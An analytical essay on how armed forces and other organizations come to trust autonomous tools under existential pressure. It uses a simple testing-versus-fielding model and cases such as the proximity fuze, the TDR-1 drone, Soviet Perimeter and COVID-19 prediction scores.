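# How organizations decide to trust new autonomous tools under existential pressure

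## What it means for an organization to trust a machine

Armies, governments and companies have to decide how much of their work to hand to machines that act without a person directing them. They have faced this choice with self-guiding weapons, uncrewed aircraft and, more recently, AI systems that write software or sort intelligence. They have sometimes given work to machines that nobody had shown to be reliable and turned down others that worked. The choice is hardest when leaders fear for the survival of the organization or the state, because careful testing takes time they may not have.

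Scholars in two fields study parts of this problem. Political scientists who work on military innovation ask why armed forces change the way they fight. Psychologists and sociologists who work on human-machine interaction ask when people follow a machine's advice and when they ignore it. Both groups use the terms "trust", "confidence", "adoption" and "reliance", but not always with the same meanings, so the terms need to be defined first.

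### Automation and autonomy

Automation means that a machine carries out steps that a person fixed in advance. An old washing machine fills, turns and drains in the same order whatever is in the drum. Autonomy means that the machine selects among actions while it runs, based on what its sensors detect. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, takes another route when it bumps into a chair leg. A straight-running torpedo is automated because it holds the course and depth that its crew set before firing. An acoustic homing torpedo is autonomous because it steers toward the noise of a ship's propellers, so the crew no longer decides exactly where it goes.

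The boundary is blurry (newer washing machines weigh the load and adjust the water), and it matters less for trust than whether a person is in control when something happens. An autonomous tool, then, is a machine or program that, once started, carries out some step of sensing, choosing or acting without a person directing it. This deliberately wide definition covers both a torpedo exploder that detonates when it detects a hull and an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using software, accounts or equipment, with limited human direction. It excludes a drone that a pilot steers by radio for the whole flight.

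### From belief to delegated authority

Organizations usually come to trust a tool in stages. Leaders first have to believe that the tool, or something like it, will matter. Then they invest in it. Adoption follows when the organization buys the tool and gives it to users, whether or not they use it. Reliance begins when users act on the tool's output in real work. The furthest stage is delegated authority, in which the tool's output takes effect without a person's separate judgment, either because a rule provides for it or because people work that way in practice.

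An organization can stop after any of these steps. Suppose an army's leaders believe that software can find vehicles in drone video faster than analysts can, so they buy it and install it at every headquarters. The analysts have seen it label haystacks as trucks, so they leave it running in a corner of the screen and keep watching the video themselves. That army has adopted the tool but does not rely on it. A year later the software has improved, and the analysts look only at the places it marks. Now they rely on it, but a vehicle still reaches the target list only when an analyst puts it there. If the commander then orders that every marked vehicle goes on the list unless somebody objects within five minutes, the commander has delegated authority to the software. The software would have much the same authority without an order if overworked analysts approved every mark without looking.

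The steps do not always come in this order. *Evolving towards military innovation* (Neads, Farrell and Galbreath, 2023) describes a roughly linear model by Michael Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, in which somebody invents a new tactic or technology, it gains support inside the institution while it incubates, and senior leaders then implement it from the top. The history of precision weapons is messier. *The Culture of Military Innovation* (Adamsky, 2010) compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel came to what strategists call the revolution in military affairs, the idea that accurate weapons linked to sensors and fast communications would change the nature of war. Soviet theorists had the idea before their forces bought the equipment. The Americans built the weapons for about a decade without rethinking how wars would go. Israel used the weapons in battle first and worked out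 a theory last, and success in the field did not give its forces an accurate idea of why the weapons had worked. Thomas Crosbie's review of *The Culture of Military Innovation* recounts that Israeli forces combined Soviet principles with American technology in Lebanon in 1982, and that the theory that spread through the Israeli military afterwards used fashionable language that many officers copied and few understood, with disastrous results.

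Organizations can also go back down the steps, but this depends on field feedback, which is evidence from real use that reaches the people who can change or withdraw the tool. The detection delay is the time between when an organization fields a faulty tool and when it accepts the fault and acts on it. During this delay, users may have stopped relying on a tool that headquarters still vouches for.

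### Confidence, trust and the organization

Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguish confidence, the belief that an unmanned aircraft can carry out a mission effectively, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. They drew this distinction from a survey of troops who direct air strikes from the ground, but could not find the point at which confidence becomes high enough to produce trust. They note that this may be because confidence had not yet risen far enough to show it. The aircraft in the survey were flown remotely by humans, so they are an imperfect match for autonomous tools, but the distinction still applies well. A commander may think a machine will probably work and still not want it overhead when soldiers' lives depend on it.

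Willingness to use a tool is also different from using it. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) distinguishes trust, reliance and authority, and adds legitimacy, which is whether people regard the arrangement as appropriate. Employees may follow a system they distrust because the procedure requires it, or value its advice but reject its right to tell them what to do. The paper gives the example of an AI system that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question the recommendation and a manager decides. In another, the same recommendation becomes the default assignment, and employees have to justify departing from it. The same software has far more influence in the second office.

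A poll of an organization's members would not reveal how far the organization trusts a tool, mainly because much of that trust is built into budgets, default settings, training courses and rules about who may overrule the machine. Those can stay in place after opinion has changed. Well-placed individuals can also come to believe in a tool before the organization does. William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, declared in 1978 that precision-guided weapons could revolutionize warfare. Yet, according to Adamsky's chapter *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs*, most of the American defense community went on treating them as a way to make existing forces more effective. American intelligence had been translating the relevant Soviet theory since the 1970s and circulating it among the services, but the Pentagon still took almost a decade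 to accept the Soviet view.

The organization partly shapes these attitudes. Neads and colleagues interviewed serving Australian Army officers about using AI in command and control, the work of directing forces in the field. The officers' views of future AI grew out of their shared experience of a decades-long digitization program, which had produced some agreement about where AI should go next. Officers judge a machine they have not yet used largely by their experience with earlier technology.

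### Existential pressure

Existential pressure is a threat that leaders see as endangering the survival of their state, force or organization. Leaders act on this perception, which can be wrong. Griffin (2017) observes in *Military Innovation Studies* that armed forces pay most attention to innovation when they feel most vulnerable, either because they think they are unready for an imminent threat or because they are coping badly with a present one.

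Existential pressure is more severe than ordinary trouble. *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime* (Gallo, 2018) borrows a distinction between distress, when members perceive that the organization is falling short of its mission, and failure, when the organization ceases to exist because it did not perform. Budget cuts and heavy casualties both cause distress. Parts of a state can also face extinction when the state itself is secure. The US Marine Corps has had to fight off possible abolition several times when nobody was threatening to conquer the United States.

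The consequences of a company failing differ from those of an invasion. When a company fails, its owners lose their money and its staff look for other jobs, but customers can usually buy from a competitor and the courts keep working. People in an invaded country may lose their lives, their liberty and the institutions that would otherwise protect them. A company's managers can also sell the business, shrink it or move into another line, options that a government under attack doesn't have.

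The difference affects who bears the risk of an unproven tool. People under invasion suffer if a new weapon fails, but they also suffer if their army loses without it, so gambling on it can be reasonable from their point of view. A company that rushes out a faulty product to save itself may harm outsiders who would have lost little had the company closed. Its leaders may feel just as much urgency, but that does not justify the risk to the same degree.

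### Why armed forces change, and how fast

Scholars of military innovation do not count every new piece of equipment as an innovation. Armies replaced horse-drawn carts with trucks without much resistance because the task stayed the same. They have a harder time with tools that force them to change how they fight. In a 2006 survey of the field, summarized by Griffin, Adam Grissom sorted explanations of military innovation into four schools, centered on civilian leaders, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. Research on how innovations spread between countries adds a fifth explanation, based on cost.

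Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), compared France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and argued that the balance of power did the most to shape their doctrines. In his account, large military organizations avoid change because it brings uncertainty. When danger to the state rises, civilian leaders intervene and force change, with help from a "maverick" officer who has the expertise they lack. Posen's cases of successful intervention are British air defense and German blitzkrieg; the French army, without such intervention, chose the defensive doctrine associated with the Maginot Line. This account implies that change comes quickly only when a state's leaders are frightened. Gallo's evidence counts against the strong form of the claim. The US Army changed its doctrine five times between the Second World War and September 2001, only once during a war, and civilians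 played little part in most of the changes. When President Kennedy did press the army to take up counterinsurgency, the effort failed. But these cases concern doctrine, mostly in peacetime, so they don't show what civilians can do about a particular weapon when an enemy is advancing.

Civilians matter much less in Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991). Senior officers develop a new "theory of victory", an account of what the next war will look like and how to win it, and then open a path to promotion for younger officers who practice the new way of fighting. The change is complete when those officers reach the top, which takes about a generation. Rosen found innovation easier in peace than in war, but two of his three peacetime cases, the US Navy's move from battleships to carriers and the Marines' move to amphibious assault, took more than two decades. Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel,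 argues in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026) that these time scales belong to the industrial age. Ukraine created a separate branch for unmanned systems in February 2024, two years into the full-scale war, and Zhuiko names "existential pressure" as one of the accelerators. The new branch meets Rosen's definition of an innovation, but nobody can know yet whether its officers will rise to command the whole force, which is the part of Rosen's argument that takes twenty years.

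Rivalry is a different motive. Harvey Sapolsky, whose work Gallo reviews, holds that a service changes when it fears that losing money and standing to a competitor would be worse than changing. After 1945, for example, the US Air Force cared chiefly about long-range bombers, and the Army wanted helicopters for supply, scouting and evacuating the wounded. The Marines saw helicopters as a new way to perform their old landing role, wrote the tactics, and flew the first airmobile operation in Korea in September 1951. Change should therefore come fastest where two services can claim the same job, and slowest where one owns it outright. But competition inside a service can slow change. For years the infantry in the US Army blocked a separate tank corps, arguing that tanks existed to support infantry.

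Scholars who stress culture, such as Adamsky, expect an organization to adopt a tool faster when it fits what the organization already values. American planners liked technical solutions, so they built precision weapons quickly but were slow to see what the weapons implied. Shocks and imitation of other professional militaries can also speed adoption. But culture is hard to tell apart from sound judgment. Elizabeth Kier, another scholar in this school, attributed France's defensive doctrine partly to its officers' belief that short-service conscripts could not manage complicated attacks. Gallo repeats the obvious reply that the officers may have been right. The same doubt applies whenever soldiers refuse a new machine and outsiders blame conservatism.

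Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* considers how much money a technology requires and how much an organization must be able to change its recruiting, training and operations to use it. Cheap tools that require little reorganization should spread fastest. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganization, and according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book, most navies preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles that could threaten a carrier to building carriers of their own. Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but require less reorganization. Suicide bombing costs little but requires more reorganization, and established groups such as the Provisional IRA, whose older methods had served them well, did not adopt it. A low price therefore does not guarantee quick adoption, and past success can slow it.

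These explanations are compatible, and Gallo argues for combining them, with outside threats explaining why a force changes and rivalry and culture shaping what it becomes. Recent work has moved in the same direction, including Schneider and Macdonald's book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the book centers on beliefs and on champions, the insiders who put their reputation and effort into getting a tool adopted.

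All five explanations are better at explaining how an organization moves from belief to adoption. They are much less useful for explaining what happens once people are using the tool, which is the subject of research on human-machine interaction. The best-known concept in that research is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Yasseri and colleagues pair it with the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people discount a machine's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes. Automation bias can delegate authority to a machine even where the rules forbid it. For example, a regulation may require an officer to approve every target a program proposes, but if the officer approves them all without reading them, the program is choosing the targets.

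## How danger changes the standard of proof

In peacetime an organization can test a new tool until it is fairly sure the tool works, because a few more months of testing do little harm. During an invasion the defender loses lives and territory in those months, so leaders may reasonably field a tool they would have kept in the laboratory a year earlier. How much proof they should demand depends on how much harm a delay would do, how much harm a faulty tool would do, and how soon they would notice the fault.

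### A simple model

The model below uses invented numbers for illustration. An army has a new tool that works with probability p. Testing takes T months and settles whether it works. A working tool saves b a month, measured in whatever the army cares about, such as lives or ships. A faulty one loses h a month for the D months the army takes to detect the fault and withdraw it.

If the tool works, fielding it at once gives the army T extra months of benefit. If it is faulty, fielding it at once costs the army D months of harm. After that, both plans lead to the same place, with a working tool in use or a faulty one on the scrap heap. Fielding at once therefore beats testing first when

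p × b × T > (1 − p) × h × D

Suppose that p is 0.5, b and h are both 10, and T is 12. The expected gain from fielding at once is 0.5 × 10 × 12 = 60. If the army would notice a fault after one month, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5, and it should go ahead. If it would need 21 months, the expected loss is 105, and it should test first. The tool is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on how quickly the army hears bad news and believes it.

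The same formula gives a standard of proof, meaning the lowest p at which fielding at once makes sense. It equals hD / (bT + hD). With T fixed at 12 months:

| Monthly benefit (b) | Monthly harm (h) | Detection delay (D) | Lowest p that justifies fielding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 month | 8% |
| 10 | 10 | 21 months | 64% |
| 30 | 10 | 21 months | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 7 months | 37% |
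| 30 | 30 | 21 months | 64% |

Arguments from danger usually rely on an increase in b, the benefit of a working tool. If a worsening war triples b, the standard falls from 64% to 37%. But danger can also raise h, the harm from a tool that fails, since soldiers in a desperate battle suffer more when a weapon fails them. If both triple, the standard doesn't change. Anyone who argues that mortal danger justifies fielding a tool now must therefore also show that the danger raises the benefit by a larger factor than the harm. Cutting the detection delay to a third lowers the standard as much as tripling the benefit, and the organization has far more control over the delay.

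The model assumes that the test always gives the right answer, that every month is like every other, and that harm to one group cancels benefit to another. It also assumes that the tool takes no factories, pilots or money away from anything else, and that the army must field it everywhere or nowhere. In practice, the army could give the tool to a few units and keep testing.

The formula doesn't work for irreversible harm, because it assumes that harm builds up month by month and stops when the army withdraws the tool. A machine that starts a nuclear war by mistake does its damage at once, so detecting the mistake quickly doesn't reduce the harm, and there may be no later months in which the tool's benefits could make up for it. Waiting can be irreversible too. A country that plans twelve months of tests and is conquered in the sixth never uses the results. Leaders who face ruin whether they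 deploy the tool or wait can't decide by comparing average outcomes.

### The proximity fuze

At the start of the Second World War, naval gunners had to estimate when each anti-aircraft shell would reach its target and set its fuze to explode at that moment. The estimates were often wrong, so ships fired as many shells as they could. The proximity fuze made this estimate unnecessary. It contained a tiny radio that transmitted waves and set off the shell when the echo from an aircraft grew strong enough, at about 70 feet. The fuze was a very simple autonomous tool, because once the gun had fired, nobody decided when the shell would explode.

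The physicist Merle Tuve began work on the fuze in August 1940. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) describes the most important test. On 29 January 1942 the Navy fired a batch of fuzes from a pilot assembly line over water, which reflects radio waves as an aircraft would. After a flight of five miles, 52% went off near the surface. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for naval weapons, told the Crosley Corporation to start pilot production without delay. *The Submarine Review* describes 50% as the success rate the Bureau required before a fuze could move from experiment to production, and adds that the Bureau applied a much higher standard before deployment. Howeth doesn't mention the 50% threshold, so the evidence that this was a formal rule is thin.

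In the model, p is the chance that the tool is worth having at all, so a 52% success rate does not mean that p = 0.52. The old method of firing did far worse than one shell in two, as Howeth points out, so a fuze that worked half the time was already a large improvement. A dud merely flew past the target, as most shells did anyway. By January 1942 the Navy had good evidence that the fuze was useful, but much less evidence that it was safe or that factories could make it in quantity.

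Tuve's fuze project could tolerate a dud in every second shell but almost no premature explosions, because a dud did far less harm than a shell that exploded in the barrel, which could kill the gun crew. According to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that took over the project in 1942, the requirement was no more than one burst at the muzzle in a million rounds.

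Testing continued throughout. In April 1942 Tuve's group fired at a full-sized aircraft target hanging from a balloon. A repeat of the January trial had a 70% success rate, and in August the cruiser *Cleveland* tried the fuze against radio-controlled target planes in Chesapeake Bay. Howeth, who was serving aboard, watched four bursts destroy all three planes early on the first day of a planned two-day trial. Mass production followed, and that autumn the factories sent 500 fuzes a day to a depot in California. The Navy flew a tenth of each day's fuzes back to Virginia for testing, so it was likely to find a bad batch quickly. One supplier had made two million miniature vacuum tubes before the project stopped its production early in 1943, because the tubes had poor characteristics and the fuzes made with them varied too much. The exploder of the Navy's Mark 14 torpedo had also worked half the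 time, in one of two live shots in 1926, but The Submarine Review records no further tests of it before the war.

The first shipment to the Pacific was only 5,000 shells, and three of the laboratory's scientists went along as naval officers to teach crews how to use them. The cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber with the new ammunition on 5 January 1943. By Howeth's figures, American ships fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed and 27,200 time-fuzed shells from their five-inch guns that year, and the proximity fuze got credit for 51% of the hits. That is roughly three times as many hits per shell as with time fuzes, though crews may not have used the two kinds in the same conditions.

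The Allies were much more cautious about losing the secret. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, banned the fuze from any place where the enemy might pick up a dud. Germany could have copied a captured fuze or learned to jam it, and the Allies could not have made the design secret again. The Chiefs kept the ban for more than a year while the fuze was working well at sea. When German flying bombs began to hit London in June 1944, they reluctantly allowed its use there, and the guns moved to the Channel coast, where they could fire over water. They dropped the ban entirely after the bombardment of Antwerp. Danger led the Chiefs to accept a greater risk of capture, but it did not lower their standard for the fuze's reliability.

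### The TDR-1 assault drone

Lieutenant Commander Delmar Fahrney had, since July 1936, run the project that gave the Navy target planes to shoot at. He introduced the word "drone" for them in a progress report. Within weeks of taking charge, he recommended using radio control to guide an aerial torpedo into a target, but the Navy's leaders wanted target planes rather than weapons. In 1937 they turned down a television-guided missile proposed by Vladimir Zworykin of the Radio Corporation of America, saying that, for the present, "the situation does not justify any expenditure of funds".

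In March 1940 the Bureau of Aeronautics, which bought the Navy's aircraft, had an old torpedo plane converted into an experimental attack drone. Howeth attributes the decision to the worsening international situation, but the technology had also improved, since target drones had been flying over the fleet for more than a year. An operator in a second aircraft steered the attack drone by radio, watching a television picture from its nose. The drone was therefore not strictly autonomous, but the Navy faced the same question of whether to rely on an unproven machine. In August 1941 the drone made about fifty simulated torpedo runs, and all but three were satisfactory.

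After Pearl Harbor, Captain Oscar Smith became a powerful supporter of the drone project and pressed the Navy to shorten its normal development process. In tests in April 1942, one drone made a torpedo run at a maneuvering destroyer and another crashed into a towed raft. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the whole Navy, saw film of the tests in May and ordered the weapon ready for combat "in quantity at the earliest practicable date". The Navy was then losing the Battle of the Atlantic and had not yet won at Midway. It raised its order from 200 drones to 1,000 seven months before the first twelve arrived.

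Rear Admiral John Towers, the head of the Bureau of Aeronautics, objected to the plan's scale. The Bureau calculated that it would take 10,000 people, including 1,300 aviators, and about $235 million. Towers worried about "premature commitments of funds, materials and personnel" that the Navy needed for the war it was already fighting, and got the order cut to 500. The simple model leaves out the fact that even a drone that works perfectly uses pilots and engines that could have gone elsewhere.

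Towers had also insisted that the aircraft industry should not have to build a weapon unproven in combat. The designers therefore had to use engines and materials from outside the industry, and the resulting drone, the TDR-1, was slow, with a speed of 140 miles an hour (Parsch, 2003, *Interstate BQ-4/TDR*). The policy was sensible for the industry, but it produced a worse weapon, and the poor performance later became a reason not to use it.

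In March 1943 King approved a plan for drone combat units, and his deputy raised the order to 3,000. The Bureau objected again, and they settled on 2,000. Fahrney was losing access to the people who made the decisions. *Drone Flight and Failure* (Chandler, 2014) reports that Towers directed him that year to have no further contact with King about the program, officially or unofficially.

When King's deputy sent Smith to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters that autumn to discuss using the drones in battle, Admiral Chester Nimitz refused them. American forces were already winning with ordinary weapons, and Nimitz would not give up carriers or airfields to try out something new. Fahrney later blamed personalities, arguing that Towers, one of the Navy's first pilots, did not want a robot to replace the aviator. Fahrney may have been partly right, but he was not a neutral witness, and Nimitz's reasons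 make sense on their own. Nimitz also proposed turning dive bombers into drones if any were suitable and available, which suggests that he did not simply dislike the idea.

The drone's supporters had also made it hard to prove that the weapon worked. King and his deputy wanted the first attack to be large, to give the enemy no time to develop countermeasures, so they didn't try a few drones in combat. The skeptics correctly went on calling the weapon unproven. Naval Aviation News' *Armed Robots* (1973) describes one missed opportunity. The drone unit was preparing to join the attack on Eniwetok planned for May 1944, but the Marshall Islands campaign went so well that American forces took the island in February.

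In February 1944 Captain H. B. Temple took over the Navy's guided-missile program and advised that the Navy had less and less need for the drone because the war was moving so fast. In March the Navy cut the order to 388. A single unit, Special Task Air Group One, reached the Solomon Islands in June, and on 30 July it flew four drones at a beached Japanese freighter as a demonstration. King then ended the program. Only a blog post, *Navy Assault Drones (1936-1944)*, gives an exact date, 8 September, but Chandler and Parsch agree that the decision came before any combat mission. The unit's commander, Robert Jones, used film of the July test to win a thirty-day trial, and the first combat attack took place on 27 September. Naval Aviation News attributes the end of production to the drones' lack of speed and range against stiffer defenses. The drones did have those limits, but King could not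 have based his decision on combat results, because he made it before the first combat mission.

Published counts of the drones' hits differ. A common figure is 31 hits from 50 drones. Parsch gives 18 from 46, Naval Aviation News gives 29 from 46, and a student history, Michigan Tech's *WWII Naval Drone Training*, gives 21 from 46. The daily combat entries in the unit's war diary, reprinted in Pacific Wrecks' *Special Task Air Group One (STAG-1)*, add up to 46 drones. The total of 50 also includes the four flown at the freighter in July.

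Hits are harder to count because people have counted different things. Chandler writes that 29 of the 46 drones detonated, and Naval Aviation News seems to have reported these as 29 "on target". Adding two direct hits in the July test would make 31. But Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike* says that 15 of the 46 were lost before reaching their objectives, which also leaves 31, and that perhaps half of those hit or came close enough to do damage. So the figure of 31 probably counts drones that exploded or arrived, and 18 out of 46, or 39%, is the better estimate of hits. Even that is generous by a strict standard, because only six of the diary's combat entries describe a clear strike on a ship or a lighthouse, with one more probable. Most of the other drones were aimed at gun positions, caves or parts of a town, where it is hard to say what counts as a miss.

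None of these targets could move, so the trial did not show how the drones would have performed against moving warships. Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* judges that American flying bombs of the period cost about as much as piloted aircraft and were less reliable, less accurate and more vulnerable. That judgment relies heavily on the Army's experiments, including worn-out bombers packed with explosives, and may be too harsh on the TDR-1. However, the unit lost no aviators. One drone operator recalled decades later that being shot down in a piloted plane would have meant a funeral. Chandler found that official discussions of the drone did not mention saving pilots' lives, so the Navy may have underestimated this benefit.

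Still, the Navy's change of mind is roughly what we would expect from the model. In May 1942 a working drone might have made up for ships and aircraft the Navy lacked. By 1944 the Navy had them, and the drone would have added less while still tying up scarce people and planes. The fuze never faced this problem because it fitted into shells for guns the ships already carried. It stayed valuable as the fleet grew, and it did not take airfields away from other uses.

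### Perimeter

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared an attack that would kill them before they could order a reply, so they built a system called Perimeter. David Hoffman gives the fullest account in *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews and on the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a former Communist Party official who dealt with missile programs. According to Hoffman, the Soviets considered but rejected a fully automatic system that would launch a nuclear counterattack with nobody left alive to order it. In the system they built, the leadership could activate Perimeter in a crisis, but duty officers in a deep bunker would take the final step. If the officers lost contact with their leaders and sensors detected nuclear explosions, they could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. The system went on duty in 1985.

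The evidence that Perimeter existed is good. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it, described it publicly, and Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was still in service. The evidence about the rejected automatic version is weaker because it rests mostly on participants' memories years later, which differ. In interviews that John Hines and colleagues conducted for the Pentagon in the early 1990s, the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that the head of the General Staff had turned down an automatic design. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, described a system that would launch automatically when its sensors were triggered. Retired officers may also prefer to remember their side as careful. It is reasonable to believe that people remained part of the launch process, but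 the accounts of the debate among senior leaders are too uncertain to treat as established history.

If Hoffman's account is right, leaders who feared annihilation still refused to let a machine make the final decision to launch. An automatic system would have been enormously valuable in a real attack, but a launch triggered by a false alarm would have been irreversible. The Soviets could not have tested the system in a real nuclear attack or withdrawn it after its first mistake. Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait when a warning came in. That argument depends on the officers in the bunker exercising some judgment. If they had trained to launch whenever the conditions were met, they may not have been much of a safeguard.

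### Prediction tools in the COVID-19 pandemic

In the spring of 2020, hospitals had to work out which patients with a new disease, COVID-19, were about to get much worse, often with too few beds and staff. Most hospitals were not in danger of closing, so the pressure was not strictly existential, but delay could kill patients, as it can kill people in war. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered a Deterioration Index, a score its software calculates from a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Epic had developed it before the pandemic, on patients without COVID-19. In April 2020, Casey Ross reported in the medical news outlet STAT that dozens of hospitals were using the index on COVID-19 patients, while many were still struggling to determine whether it worked for them.

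Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan released one of the first independent evaluations that same month and published it in a journal in 2021. They examined 392 hospital stays. In 103 of them the patient got worse, which meant needing intensive care or a ventilator, or dying. When one patient in a pair got worse and the other didn't, the one who got worse had the higher index score 79% of the time. Of the patients who reached a high cutoff, 74% got worse, but only 39% of all the patients who got worse reached it. A doctor could sensibly treat a high score as a reason to look at a patient again, but would have been wrong to take a score below the cutoff as reassurance.

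The index was better than much of what researchers were producing. Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review of COVID-19 prediction models in the *BMJ*. In the first version, published in April 2020, they rated all 31 models at high risk of bias and recommended none for use. By the fourth update, they had assessed 606 instances in which researchers developed or tested a model to predict how patients would fare. They rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk, most often faulting small samples and poor checks of performance. Even in the sounder studies, models usually did worse on new patients than on the patients their developers had used. A study at high risk of bias can't show how good its model is, though the model may still be good, and many of these models may never have been used in a hospital. But the review gives a hospital good reason to set p well below what a model's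 developers would suggest.

The case for using the index early was that doctors still decided on treatment and could ignore it, and that a hospital could switch it off. But its errors were harder to notice than a shell that fails to explode. Doctors expected deaths from COVID-19, so the death of a patient with a low score would not by itself reveal a fault in the index. A hospital could find the fault only by comparing the scores of hundreds of patients with what happened to them, and until it did, a misleading score could stay in use indefinitely.

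## What leaders believe about the future of war

Military leaders often buy weapons for a war that has not begun, so they must rely partly on what they believe that war will be like. They cannot yet check results the way a hospital can compare a tool's predictions with what happened to its patients. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald argue that beliefs about future war explain much of what the United States has bought.

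The book grew out of a conversation at a Marine base, where Schneider and Macdonald were interviewing troops who call in air strikes. The Marines explained why they distrusted remotely flown aircraft when their own people were close to the target. Then one said that they might not like it, but "unmanned is inevitable", as Schneider recalls in the first episode of the Hoover Institution's podcast about the book.

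"Unmanned" here means any technology that puts distance between people and the violence of war, including mines, torpedoes, missiles and satellites as well as drones. The United States could have invested in any of these. Over the past three decades it spent heavily on remotely piloted aircraft, above all the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, while its mines hardly changed and it was slow to buy cheap drones. Technical progress alone doesn't explain this pattern, because missiles and mines could have benefited from it too. The size of the budget doesn't explain it either, because somebody had to choose what to spend it on. It is also odd that the Air Force, a service led by pilots, bought so many aircraft with no pilot aboard.

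A crew steers the Predator by satellite link, so, like the TDR-1, it is not strictly autonomous, but the Air Force's reasons for relying on it are unusually well documented.

### Military revolutions and casualty aversion

People who believe in military revolutions think that a few technologies change war abruptly, and that the countries that master them first leap ahead. They cite railroads, rifles and the telegraph in the nineteenth century, and tanks, aircraft and radio in the twentieth. They think waiting for proof is dangerous because a rival may gain a lead that is hard to reverse.

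Belief in casualty aversion is the view that the American public will stop supporting a war if too many American soldiers die. Officers who had served in Vietnam blamed televised casualties for the loss of public support. Some of them later ran the armed forces, including Colin Powell, who became chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1989. In the simple model, belief in revolutions raises b, the benefit of having a working tool early, while belief in casualty aversion lowers h, the harm from a faulty one, because a drone that crashes kills no crew.

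The belief that Americans are averse to casualties is only partly true. Schneider encountered it as a new Air Force officer in 2005, then learned in graduate school that later research had qualified it. At the Hoover Institution's launch of the book, she said Americans mind casualties most when they don't believe in a war or expect to lose it. Officers had kept writing papers about force protection as though the original finding were settled. The belief could still shape budgets, because leaders acted on what they thought voters would tolerate.

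The two beliefs lead people to favor different machines. Somebody who expects a revolution wants speed, and so favors linking sensors to long-range missiles and leaving fewer decisions to people. Worry about casualties leads instead to machines that offer distance and control, such as an aircraft that can watch a house for hours while its crew stays safe. Hoover Institution's *Airland unmanned battle Vietnam to the fall of the wall*, another episode of the podcast, gives an example from the 1980s. Israel had used drones to help its piloted aircraft attack air defenses. After Syria shot down American aircraft over Lebanon in 1983, the US Navy bought an Israeli drone, the Pioneer, but mainly to avoid risking pilots on reconnaissance flights.

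### Service identity and shocks

Schneider considers service identity, or each armed service's idea of its purpose and how it should fight, more important than either belief. In *Investing in Emerging Technologies* (Schneider, 2023), she writes that the services have generally put crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles first, munitions and support equipment second, and unmanned vehicles last. In the 1970s the Air Force resisted cruise missiles because they weakened the case for its new B-1 bomber. It also tried several times to cut the GPS satellites.

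Rivalry between the services can outweigh these preferences. The Air Force is the youngest of the services Schneider compares and worries most about its independence, so it has sometimes taken on a machine it didn't much want in order to keep it from the Army. The rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán recalled that Air Force leaders used to call missiles "pilotless aircraft" for this reason.

Shocks can also break the usual pattern. In Vietnam, where Soviet-made missiles threatened American pilots, the Air Force flew more than 4,000 drone sorties, many to photograph defended sites. The end of the Cold War removed the enemy that had justified much of the defense budget. The September 11, 2001 attacks brought much more money and a war against enemies with little air defense. Money spent after a shock has lasting effects because, when budgets shrink, the services tend to keep what they already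 have and cut newer projects.

Wes Hutto, who reviewed the book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, finds this causal process ambiguous. Schneider and Macdonald give much of the credit to champions who act at the right moment, but in their account, champions fail when their technology doesn't suit the moment. Hutto therefore suspects that events were driving the champions. Events do seem to have determined when money became available, but they didn't fully determine what it was spent on, so people with an idea ready could influence the choice.

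### From Andrew Marshall's office to the budget

Andrew Marshall had an idea about the future of war. He ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office, from the Nixon administration until the Obama administration. The office compared American military strength with that of rivals. Marshall had no authority to buy weapons or write war plans, but the Hoover Institution's *American Primacy and the Information Revolution* traces how his office influenced people who did.

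Marshall's staff read the Soviet theorists who considered America's precision weapons revolutionary, and Israel's success in Lebanon in 1982 seemed to support that view. In 1986 Marshall organized a working group for a government commission on long-term strategy. The group included James Roche, who later became secretary of the Air Force, and Stephen Rosen, whose theory holds that innovation depends on promoting younger officers. The commission's report presented unmanned vehicles, smart mines and cruise missiles as replacements for more expensive piloted aircraft.

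Marshall promoted the idea, but in 1989 he gave the strategist Andrew Krepinevich a year to work out whether the Soviets were right and what the United States should do if they were. He also wanted to know how to encourage the Soviets to waste money if they were wrong, and how to hedge in case the Americans wrongly dismissed the Soviet view.

The idea then had a public success in the Gulf War of 1991. Dick Cheney, the defense secretary, said the war had shown the possibilities of a "military technological revolution". The idea spread to officials with money to spend, such as Frank Kendall, who directed the Pentagon's tactical warfare programs and wrote an early article on the subject. Some of Marshall's associates later reached high office. Robert Work, who had taken part in Marshall's war games, became deputy defense secretary under Obama and persuaded Congress to fund more autonomous systems.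 He also signed the memo that created Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyze drone video with AI.

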